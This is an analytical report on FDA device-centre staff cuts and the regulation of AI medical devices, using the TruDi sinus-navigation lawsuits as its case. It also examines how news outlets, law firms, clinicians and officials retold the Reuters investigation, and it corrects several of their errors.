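Two former employees told Reuters that some device reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. The FDA hasn't published workloads for individual teams, but MedTech Dive and the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* give figures for the whole device centre (the Center for Devices and Radiological Health). The FDA's fiscal year runs from October to September.

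| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Employees at the device centre | 2,260 | 1,782 (on 30 September) |
| 510(k) applications received (fiscal year) | 3,657 | 4,151 |
| Average staff hours per 510(k) review (fiscal year) | 106 | 104 |
| Fees collected from device companies (fiscal year) | $346 million | $420 million |
| Novel devices authorised | 120 | 124 |
| Guidance documents issued | 38 | 21 |

The centre left its 2025 employee count out of its annual report, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, did not give it to reporters who asked. The figure of 1,782 comes from a table about which employees have to log their hours. If both counts cover the same kinds of staff, the centre lost 21% of its employees in about a year, close to the 22% that ProPublica reported in August 2025.

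Multiplying the number of applications by the hours spent on each suggests that 510(k) reviews took about 11% more work in 2025 than in 2024. Staff time in the office that reviews devices fell by about 2% over the fiscal year, which would mean roughly 13% more work per reviewer. That figure is too low, because the fiscal year began more than four months before the layoffs. If 21% fewer people had shared the work evenly, each would have had about 40% more, but many of those who left were not reviewers. MedTech Dive reported that the centre's management and communications offices were among the hardest hit.

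The average reviewer's workload therefore probably grew to well short of double. The former employees said only that it doubled for "some" reviewers, which is believable because workloads could have doubled on a team that lost half its members.

According to FDA figures, however, the laboratory office's staff time on device reviews and related work rose from the equivalent of about 37 full-time employees to about 52. The scientists who stayed may have spent more time on applications and less on research, or the office may have gained people from elsewhere. The figures cover the whole office, so they don't show what happened to its AI work.

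Andrew Nixon, an HHS spokesperson, told Reuters that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product. He said patient safety was the agency's highest priority and that it was still recruiting experts in AI and digital health.

### Whether reviews became slower or worse

The FDA and the device industry have agreed on targets for how quickly the agency decides on applications. For 510(k) applications from fiscal 2024, the FDA made 99% of decisions within its own time limit, against a target of 95%. The average total time from application to decision, which also includes the time companies take to answer questions, was 139 days, longer than the goal of 124.

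The cuts probably did not cause the FDA to miss that goal. An application that arrived on the last day of fiscal 2024 and took 139 days would have received its decision in mid-February 2025, just as the layoffs began. Most other applications from that year would have received theirs earlier.

The average 510(k) clearance took about 156 days in the first half of 2026, longer than in 2025, according to a report by the investment bank BTIG cited in MedTech Dive (2026). BTIG may calculate its average differently from the FDA, but the cuts may well have contributed to the increase.

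Speed is a poor measure of safety in any case. A reviewer can meet a deadline by asking fewer questions. Lawyers and consultants who work with the FDA told MedTech Dive about problems that the timing targets would not capture:

- Jason Brooke, an attorney, said that one client had received advice on how to analyse its AI's performance, and that a year later the agency changed its expectations about performance targets.
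- Philip Desjardins, a partner at Arnold & Porter, said that letters listing the problems with an application had become less detailed, so companies didn't know how to respond.
- Son Nguyen, a lawyer at Cooley who used to work at the FDA, said that new staff sometimes took over in the middle of a review and were more cautious than the people they replaced.

These people work for companies that want clearance, so they are more likely to notice a delay or a change of mind than a hazard that a reviewer overlooked. Nguyen's example involves a more cautious reviewer, who may catch more hazards, not fewer. A former reviewer told Reuters that things are "more likely to be missed" when resources are short. That is plausible, but neither Reuters nor MedTech Dive identified an AI device that the FDA cleared after the cuts despite a fault that a larger team would have caught.

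Recalls may eventually provide better evidence. Lee and colleagues found that many recalls of AI devices come within a year of authorisation, so researchers could compare recalls of devices cleared in late 2025 and 2026 with recalls of those cleared before the cuts. They would have to allow for differences in the types of device.

The staff who review applications also help to classify recalls and track adverse events, so work on devices already in use depends on them too. The centre issued 59 warning letters and posted 110 recall notices in 2025, more than the year before. These figures suggest that it continued to act on known problems, but they don't show how well it was checking injury reports for new ones.

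### Rehiring and money

The FDA told MedTech Dive in early 2026 that it was hiring more than 1,000 reviewers, inspectors and investigators, but on 25 March it had only 13 jobs posted on the government's employment site. By October, the headline of RAPS's *Tarver* (2026) described the device centre, which Michelle Tarver directs, as on a "recruiting tear". RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that some staff feared a new HHS performance assessment could lead to more layoffs. In November, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) described the agency as a whole as still recovering from the exodus of staff.

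New staff won't replace the lost experience quickly. Sean Boyd, a former head of one of the centre's offices, estimated that training a reviewer takes two to three years. By that estimate, someone who started in late 2026 would be fully trained between late 2028 and late 2029.

A lack of money from industry doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Companies pay the FDA fees when they apply to sell a device and when they register their facilities, and the agency collected 21% more in fiscal 2025 than the year before. It made 79 of the 83 hires it had promised for that year, and blamed a government-wide hiring freeze for the shortfall. But an FDA employee who moves to a new job within the agency can count as a hire, so the workforce could have shrunk a lot despite the 79 hires. Mark Leahey, who heads a trade group for device makers, said the number of net new hires in device review had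 fallen over the last few years (MedTech Dive (2026)).

The next fee agreement covers fiscal years 2028 to 2032 and is worth about $580 million a year. Congress has to pass it by 30 September 2027. It drops the hiring targets, and the device centre will instead publish its staff numbers by office twice a year, which would at least prevent another dispute over headcount. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)* also promises more investment in the Digital Health Center of Excellence but sets no staffing target for it.

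### Why the cuts can't explain the TruDi cases

The layoffs began in February 2025, 21 months after the later of the two operations that led to lawsuits, so they cannot have affected what the FDA did about TruDi before either patient was hurt.

The FDA was adding AI scientists at about the time of Erin Ralph's operation. More of them might not have helped, because Acclarent probably launched the AI features without a new application. If so, no reviewer would have been able to test TruSeg before surgeons used it.

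Before the cuts, the FDA had also cleared the versions of Sonio Detect and Medtronic's filter that were later the subject of complaints. But the cuts could have affected how the agency followed up on complaints. The one about Sonio Detect reached the FDA in June 2025, after the layoffs, and some of the TruDi reports may have as well. A smaller staff would have had less time to question the companies. Nobody has shown that the cuts weakened follow-up, and the FDA does not discuss possible or ongoing compliance matters.

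The staff cuts Reuters reported are better understood as a reason to worry about devices the FDA has reviewed since 2025 than as the cause of the injuries reported in the same article.

### Whether 510(k) clearance suits AI

Alexander Everhart told Reuters that the FDA's traditional approach to devices is "not up to the task" of ensuring that AI products are safe and effective, and pointed out that makers can rely on predicates that had no AI. This criticism would apply even if the agency were fully staffed.

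A comparison with an older device works best when both do the same job. The company that applied to sell TruDi's second version could compare its average error in locating an instrument with the errors of two earlier systems. But if the older device never labelled anatomy, it has no score to compare with TruSeg's. A reviewer could conclude that the new system locates an instrument as well as the old one without knowing whether it outlines the carotid artery correctly. If the next version then uses this one as its predicate, later reviews may never include that test.

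The best reply is that the FDA can ask for performance data in a 510(k) review when a new device uses different technology. The public error rates for Sonio Detect, for example, come from a 510(k) application. Reviews are also more thorough than they used to be. They took an average of 104 staff hours in 2025, about five times the 20 hours the US Supreme Court cited in *Medtronic v. Lohr* in 1996.

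Fast review also benefits patients. Acclarent fixed the 2023 curette fault with a software update, and a long review of every update would have left surgeons using the faulty version for longer, or without the curette. RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency* quotes the FDA's acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, on the agency's commitment to "removing barriers" that delay access to medical products. He was defending the fee agreement, but the same argument applies to 510(k) clearance.

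Requiring premarket approval, the stricter route, for every device would also be impractical. Each application for premarket approval took an average of 2,077 staff hours in fiscal 2025. At that rate, the 4,151 applications made through the 510(k) route that year would have needed more than 4,100 full-time reviewers, over twice the device centre's workforce.

Limiting the change to AI devices would cost much less. The FDA authorised roughly 250 of them a year between 2023 and September 2025. If nearly all of them went through 510(k), moving them to premarket approval would take about 240 more full-time staff. Reviewing them for 717 hours each, the average for De Novo, the route for new types of device, would instead take about 70 more. These rough estimates leave out the cost to companies and the delay for patients, but they suggest the FDA could afford to review AI devices more closely if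 it can find and keep the specialists.

Nixon's assurance that the same standards apply to every product addresses the worry about staffing better than it addresses Everhart's objection. Everhart objects to applying the same standard to AI when that standard is a comparison with an older device.

Everhart seems right that the comparison alone is not enough, but the examples don't show that 510(k) clearance must be abandoned. The FDA could require every application for an AI feature to include a test of what that feature does, and it could publish the result. The agency has been slow to settle even the narrower question of which predicates companies should choose, and its plans for fiscal 2026 listed its guidance on that subject as "under construction."

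TruDi also fits this criticism poorly, because the problem was probably that Acclarent submitted no comparison for the AI features, rather than that a reviewer accepted a poor one. The case better fits another of Everhart's remarks, that the system relies "on manufacturers to do a good job".

### Plans for changes after sale

A company that retrains its AI on new scans several times a year ordinarily has to decide each time whether the change is big enough to need a new clearance. A predetermined change control plan is meant to settle this in advance. In it, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, what result counts as a pass, and what could go wrong. The FDA reviews the plan with the original application. The company can then release any change that fits the plan and passes the tests without applying again, as the law firm Maynard Nexsen's *The AI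 in SaMD Trifecta* explains.

*FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the agency issued guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and a final version in August 2025. MedTech Dive reported that this was the only final guidance on AI that the agency's device centre issued in 2025.

Such a plan for TruSeg might, for example, have let Acclarent release a retrained version if it outlined the carotid artery to within 1 mm in 95% of test scans. The FDA would have seen that target before any patient was involved and could have rejected it as too low. If Acclarent set a goal of "only 80% accuracy", as Donna Fernihough alleges, it would have had to state in the plan what the 80% measured.

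But TruSeg was a new feature, not an improvement to one the FDA had already reviewed. A plan could have covered its launch only if the application in January 2020, twenty months before the company announced TruSeg, had described the feature in enough detail to test. Even with these plans, a company can still decide that a change is too small to need FDA review, which is probably what happened in 2021.

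A plan might have done more about the curette. If it had required Acclarent to check the displayed position of every compatible instrument after each software change, that check should have caught the fault in version 2.3.1. A careful manufacturer would run the check anyway, but the plan would have made it a commitment to the FDA.

Every change that fits a plan reaches patients without another FDA review, so a mistake in the plan could affect several releases. Judging whether the proposed tests are good enough takes the kind of expertise that the two AI units lost. The draft fee agreement provides for technical experts to support reviews of the plans (FDA).

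### The 2025 draft guidance

In January 2025, just before the cuts, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. It covers the whole life of a product, from the data used to develop it to monitoring after sale. *FDA Issues Draft Lifecycle Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* lists the guidance's main topics, including risk assessment, training data management, testing, the user interface and the public summary of the application. Tarver told a conference in April 2026 that companies should test an algorithm on the population it is intended for, and that the draft also deals with models that "drift", or become less accurate over time.

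For TruDi, this would have helped most in the public summary. The summary of version 3, from 2023, doesn't mention AI. Surgeons could have learned from a fuller one whether TruSeg labelled the carotid arteries, how far its outlines typically were from an expert's, and whether it did worse in patients with unusual sinuses. Lawyers on both sides could also have cited a published figure for TruSeg's accuracy.

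It would not have shown what was on the screen during either operation. It would also have come too late for both patients if the version 3 application, which the FDA received in June 2023, was the first to describe TruSeg. Guidance also isn't binding, and guidance about applications has little effect on a company that doesn't submit one.

The FDA still had not finalised the guidance by October 2026. MedTech Dive reported that for fiscal 2026 it was on a lower-priority list of documents that the agency would finish only if it had the resources. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) described it as a top priority for fiscal 2027. This delay may be one of the clearer effects of the cuts, since the device centre kept reviewing applications but issued 21 guidance documents in 2025, down from 38. But the administration also wanted less regulation, which could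 account for part of the drop.

### Measuring performance in real use

In September 2025, the FDA requested public comment on how companies and hospitals should measure the performance of AI devices in everyday use, including how to detect declines. The request imposed no duties, so it could not have changed anything about TruDi by itself. It is more useful to ask whether the kind of monitoring it covered would have made a difference.

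That depends on the fault. The curette error would have been easy to find. If a software update had moved the curette's icon by 5 mm, a few checks of the curette against bone, like those in Allen and colleagues' study, would have revealed it.

Detecting mislabelled anatomy would take more work, because someone has to identify the anatomy correctly. Acclarent could have taken 200 scans from ordinary operations, asked radiologists to outline the carotid arteries and eyes, and compared their outlines with the software's. This would have shown whether TruSeg was as accurate in practice as in testing. Looking only for a decline in accuracy would not have been enough, because Fernihough alleges that the software was unreliable from the start, and a constant error rate would not show up as a decline.

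Both methods might miss a rare failure in a single operation. Explaining it would require the log and images from that operation, so the most useful rule for such cases would require manufacturers to save what the AI displayed and let injured patients obtain it.

The FDA has not turned the request into a requirement. The only new draft among its guidance priorities for fiscal 2027 is about generative AI, so the agency does not seem close to issuing separate guidance on real-world performance.

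### What else changed in 2026

Several other policies that the FDA announced or developed around this time sound relevant to TruDi but would probably have made little difference:

- **Exemptions for some software.** In early 2026, the agency exempted more wellness features and tools that support doctors' decisions from device regulation. By law, the exemption for decision support does not cover software that analyses medical images, so TruSeg should still count as a device.
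- **The TEMPO pilot.** Makers of digital health devices can ask the FDA to waive some requirements before sale while they collect data on patients. This might suit an app for a long-term illness. It would be a risky bargain for surgical navigation, where the first sign of a problem could be a stroke.
- **Surgical robots.** In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance on applications for robotically assisted surgical devices. TruDi shows a surgeon where an instrument is but doesn't move it, so the guidance probably would not apply.

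The new fee agreement matters more because it determines what industry money can pay for. The FDA's draft text restricts the fees set aside for real-world evidence "solely to advancement of premarket uses". This evidence includes health records, insurance claims and wearable-device data, which companies can use to support an application for a new product or a new use of an existing one.

Patient groups objected at a public meeting in August 2026. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, argued that the best real-world data come after a device is on sale. In *FDA Public Meeting on MDUFA VI*, she also said that fewer than 5% of the devices the FDA regulates have clinical trials of safety or effectiveness before sale, and that fees should therefore help pay for timely reviews afterwards. Companies have an understandable reason to resist, since they agreed to the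 fees in return for faster decisions on their applications.

Under the draft, the real-world evidence money could pay for a study that helps Integra get another version of TruDi cleared, but not for one whose only purpose is to find out whether the version already in hospitals is hurting people.

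## How the press, clinicians, lawyers and officials responded

Other outlets began summarizing the investigation within a day. Their articles added no new evidence about whether AI had contributed to an injury, but several presented the link as more certain than Reuters had.

### How the story changed in retelling

Reuters wrote in the fifth paragraph of its article that it was "not clear what role AI may have played" in the TruDi cases. The headline mentioned "botched surgeries" but not this uncertainty.

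The strongest causal claim came from de Boer's *AI Enters the Operating Room*, an article for the technology site Gadget Review, which listed as a key takeaway that the AI upgrade "triggered 1,250% increase in FDA injury reports". Reports rose from eight to 100, an increase of 1,150%, and the 100 include malfunctions that hurt nobody. The number of people reported injured rose from one to ten, or 900%. The word "triggered" is a bigger problem, because the reports show only that the increase came after the upgrade. Later in the article, de Boer wrote more carefully that the upgrade "coincided with" the increase and that the reports don't prove causation.

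Gizmodo's headline, *The Last ‘Person’ You Want Handling Your Surgery Is a Hallucinating Robot*, misdescribes TruDi, which doesn't move any instruments. "Hallucination" usually means that a generative model, such as a chatbot, has made something up, and Reuters used the word only once, about the work of FDA scientists. Gizmodo also suggested that AI had started "costing human lives", although Reuters reported no deaths. It said the FDA had not blamed AI because the incidents were "still under review", but Reuters described no such review. Adverse-event reports aren't meant to establish cause, so the FDA may never say whether AI was to blame.

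Gizmodo's largest numerical error was about recalls. It wrote that 43% of AI-enabled devices had problems bad enough to take them off the market within a year, which would be about 580 of the 1,357 devices on the FDA AI list. In the research letter behind the figure, 43% was the share of recalls that came within a year of authorisation, and only an estimated 3.4% of devices had a recall that early. Recalls also don't always take a product off the market. In 2023, for example, Acclarent corrected TruDi with a software update.

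Ambiguous wording in the Reuters article probably led to some mistakes in later coverage. Reuters compared the 43% with "the recall rate" of similar devices, and Tom's Hardware's *Adding AI to sinus surgery system saw malfunctions rocket* then reported that AI devices had twice the normal recall rate. Reuters also wrote that the surgeon in Erin Ralph's operation was using TruDi, "which uses AI, to confirm the position of his instruments". Tangermann, in Futurism's *AI-Powered Surgery Tool Repeatedly Injuring Patients, Lawsuits Claim*, took this to mean that the AI itself confirms the position. As far as the public evidence shows, magnetic tracking does that, while the AI labels the scan and plans routes. The mistake matters because it would make every misplaced icon look like an AI failure.

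Other outlets introduced errors of their own:

- VICE's *AI-Powered Tools in the Operating Room Is Probably a Bad Idea* placed Integra under Johnson & Johnson, which had in fact sold Acclarent to Integra. It also claimed that the FDA approved TruDi on the promise that machine learning would make surgery safer. The agency's public summary of version 3 doesn't mention machine learning.
- Modern Diplomacy's *As AI Enters Surgery, Reports Mount of Complications and Mistakes* (2026) dropped the word "allegedly" and attributed most of the injuries to incorrect information from TruDi.
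- Bennett (2026), in *AI surgery tool blamed for injuring patients instead of helping heal them*, an article for the entertainment site Dexerto, mentioned "hundreds of complaints", whereas Reuters had counted at least 100 reports.

Most of these writers kept some of the caveats. Bennett noted that Reuters could not verify the lawsuits, and Tangermann wrote that the role of AI was still unclear. VICE reported the recall figure correctly. Tom's Hardware ran a lurid headline about "skull-puncturing errors" and opened by describing blood spraying around the operating room, but its second paragraph warned that the reports did not prove AI was the cause.

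The trade publication MD+DI, in an article republished by Patsnap Synapse, opened with "horrific patient outcomes" but also included the warning about cause and the answers from Integra, Medtronic and Samsung Medison. Aaj News' *AI-enhanced medical device faces scrutiny after injury reports* (2026) had a plain headline and kept the words "unconfirmed" and "reportedly". It is a two-minute article, so the other outlets could have included these words too.

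But a warning about what caused the injuries doesn't correct misunderstandings of what the device does. One commenter on the Tom's Hardware article assumed that companies had taken a remote-controlled surgical robot and replaced the surgeon with AI.

### The incident-database entries

The AI Incident Database added Ralph's case as incident 1436 on 28 March 2026 and Donna Fernihough's as incident 1528 on 9 June. Each entry has a line that begins with "Alleged". In Ralph's entry, the allegation is that Acclarent developed an AI system that her surgeon, Marc Dean, deployed and that harmed her.

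"Alleged" applies to all three parts of that line. It means that the database is recording a claim, not that its editors investigated and confirmed it. Acclarent disputes the last part and also the first, saying it only distributed TruDi. Both entries include the companies' denials.

Fernihough's entry lists Integra among the alleged developers, although Integra bought the business almost a year after her operation, so readers should take the word "alleged" seriously. The entry also lists "patients" and "surgical patients" in general among those harmed. These labels may help people search the database, but they are a poor guide to who developed the device or who was harmed.

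The AI Incident Database lists two news reports for Fernihough's case, one from Reuters and one from Futurism. The Futurism article relied on Reuters for its account, so it is not independent confirmation. A researcher who counted the two incidents as injuries caused by AI would be relying on unproven allegations that involve the same device and surgeon.

### Law firms looking for clients

Morgan & Morgan, a large American personal injury law firm, published several web pages inviting patients to contact it about TruDi. The firm charges clients only if it wins, so it has a financial reason to attract many possible cases and choose among them.

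One Morgan & Morgan page misdates the 2023 software recall to October 2025. The page mentions a problem with "certain revisions of components", which suggests that the firm merged the software recall with that month's recall of TruDi's adapters. It also lists a torn carotid artery among the complications "linked to the TruDi system", although the FDA's record of the software recall doesn't mention carotid injuries. A patient could easily conclude that the FDA recalled TruDi in 2025 because it caused strokes.

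Two other pages describe the wrong kind of surgery. Morgan & Morgan's *TruDi Navigation System Lawsuits* says the system helps surgeons place screws and rods in orthopaedic and spine operations, but also calls it a device for ear, nose and throat surgery. The firm's *My Robotic Surgery Went Wrong. Could TruDi Navigation Be the Cause?* lists misplaced implants as a possible sign of a navigation error. TruDi is for sinus and skull base surgery, so someone with a badly placed spinal screw has no reason to suspect it.

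Morgan & Morgan's main page for clients, *Dealing With a Botched Sinus Surgery?*, describes the relevant operations. One of the firm's attorneys reviewed the page in May 2026.

Some of the firm's advice is sensible. It tells patients to request their operative reports and imaging, look for the device's calibration logs, and keep track of the deadline for suing. The records could help show whether TruDi misled a surgeon.

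### Surgeons and operating-room professionals

Jenna Congdon, an intensive care nurse, also used the law firm's main page as a source for *AI in the OR*, a *Journal of Medical Internet Research* article about responsibility for surgical AI. Congdon (2026) asked who is at fault if an autonomous system fails, and gave as an example the "recent recall" of the "TrueDi" system, with a link to the firm's page.

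This was a poor example because TruDi is not autonomous and no public evidence connects any of its recalls to machine learning. The law firm's page attributes the recall to a software defect but gives no date, so readers who followed the link would not learn that the software recall began in 2023. Congdon's statement that liability remains unresolved was better supported, as the two Texas lawsuits show.

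Ehsan Jazini, the surgeon interviewed for the article, operates on spines and uses AI in his practice. He expected it to help surgeons treat more people more safely, but said "it has to be done with guardrails". He was talking about surgical AI in general, not TruDi.

Four days after the investigation appeared, the trade journalist Joe Paone wrote in *ICYMI* (2026) that Reuters had "spread some more bad vibes about AI" and that negative stories about the technology can become "accepted truths" among the public. Paone had recently taken charge of editorial strategy at a publication for operating room managers with an audience of more than 100,000 professionals (Cucci, 2025, *OR Manager Welcomes New Content Director Joe Paone*).

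Paone had a point about how such stories spread, as the hallucinating robot shows. But the same article described the investigation as being about errors "caused by faulty AI performance", which is a stronger claim than Reuters made. The article identified no factual mistakes in the investigation and linked to the full text.

The American Academy of Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery, the main American society for ear, nose and throat surgeons, does not appear to have commented publicly on the investigation. *American Academy of Otolaryngology-Head and Neck Surgery (AAO-HNS) Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Ayoub, Rameau and colleagues, 2024) had earlier set out a task force's guidance on the benefits of AI in the specialty and the practical, ethical and legal problems it raises.

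A 2026 journal article quoted by Congdon may help explain the silence. It described surgeons' involvement in governing AI tools as "scattered" and said that many surgical societies have no permanent staff contact with regulators, while technology developers are always present. Ortho Spine News' *Integra LifeSciences to Highlight ENT and Instruments Portfolios* (2026) announced in October that Integra would promote its ear, nose and throat products at the academy foundation's annual meeting and sponsor research presentations there. Companies often do this at medical conferences, and it is not evidence that Integra influenced the academy.

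### Patient-safety groups and the device industry

ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, was already worried about medical AI, but mostly about uses other than surgical devices. *ECRI lists its Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (Paone, 2026) reported in January that the organisation had ranked chatbot misuse as the year's top technology hazard. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* put AI in diagnosis first in a separate list of patient-safety concerns. ECRI had made no public statement about TruDi by early December 2026.

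Scott Whitaker, president of AdvaMed, the main trade group for American device makers, had criticised the FDA's staff cuts a year before the investigation. An article republished by Patsnap Synapse quoted his warning that reviewers without AI expertise would make "slower and potentially inappropriately conservative decisions". The former reviewer who spoke to Reuters worried that such reviewers would miss things. Both could be right, since a reviewer who doesn't understand a product may demand unnecessary tests and overlook a necessary one.

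Integra does not seem to have gone beyond the denial it gave Reuters, for example by publishing figures on TruSeg's accuracy.

### Congress and the FDA

By early December 2026, the FDA had announced no recall, safety warning or enforcement action over TruDi's AI. No member of Congress appears to have publicly requested an inquiry into the device. The FDA doesn't discuss possible or ongoing compliance matters, so it could be investigating privately.

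The Senate HELP Committee, which oversees the FDA, published a report on FDA reform on 17 February, eight days after the investigation, according to Innolitics' *US Senate Mandates New Tailwinds for AI/ML Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The committee had a different complaint about device reviews. It criticised some review teams as unpredictable and pointed to a 1997 law that tells the FDA to take the "least burdensome" approach to devices. Given the timing, the committee had probably written most of the report before the investigation appeared.

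Congress had told the FDA to assess whether it needs new legal powers to monitor the performance and safety of AI devices in use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers. The agency had 90 days from the passage of its 2026 funding to report back. The June briefing doesn't mention TruDi or Reuters. It traces similar concerns to 2024, when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the legal changes it needed.

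The FDA also asked for public comment on generative AI in medical devices, including how to monitor it after sale (FDA 2026). The request would not cover software that only labels a scan, as TruSeg does.

A more relevant FDA decision came in April 2026, although it did not concern TruDi. Harrison.ai, which makes AI for reading medical images, had asked the agency to let companies skip review for some new AI products if they already had clearance for a related one and promised to monitor performance after sale. *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* (Aguilar, 2026) reported that the agency refused, even though the administration wanted fewer barriers for AI companies and the new head of the FDA's digital health center had worked for a Harrison.ai subsidiary. The FDA objected that the plan would let manufacturers decide how to control risks without the agency reviewing each device.

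Harrison.ai had argued that few adverse events were linked to these products. The FDA replied that mistakes such as false positives aren't recorded as adverse events, and that its own reviews may help keep the numbers low. The first point also applies to TruDi. If TruSeg mislabels an artery and the surgeon notices in time, the hospital doesn't have to report it.
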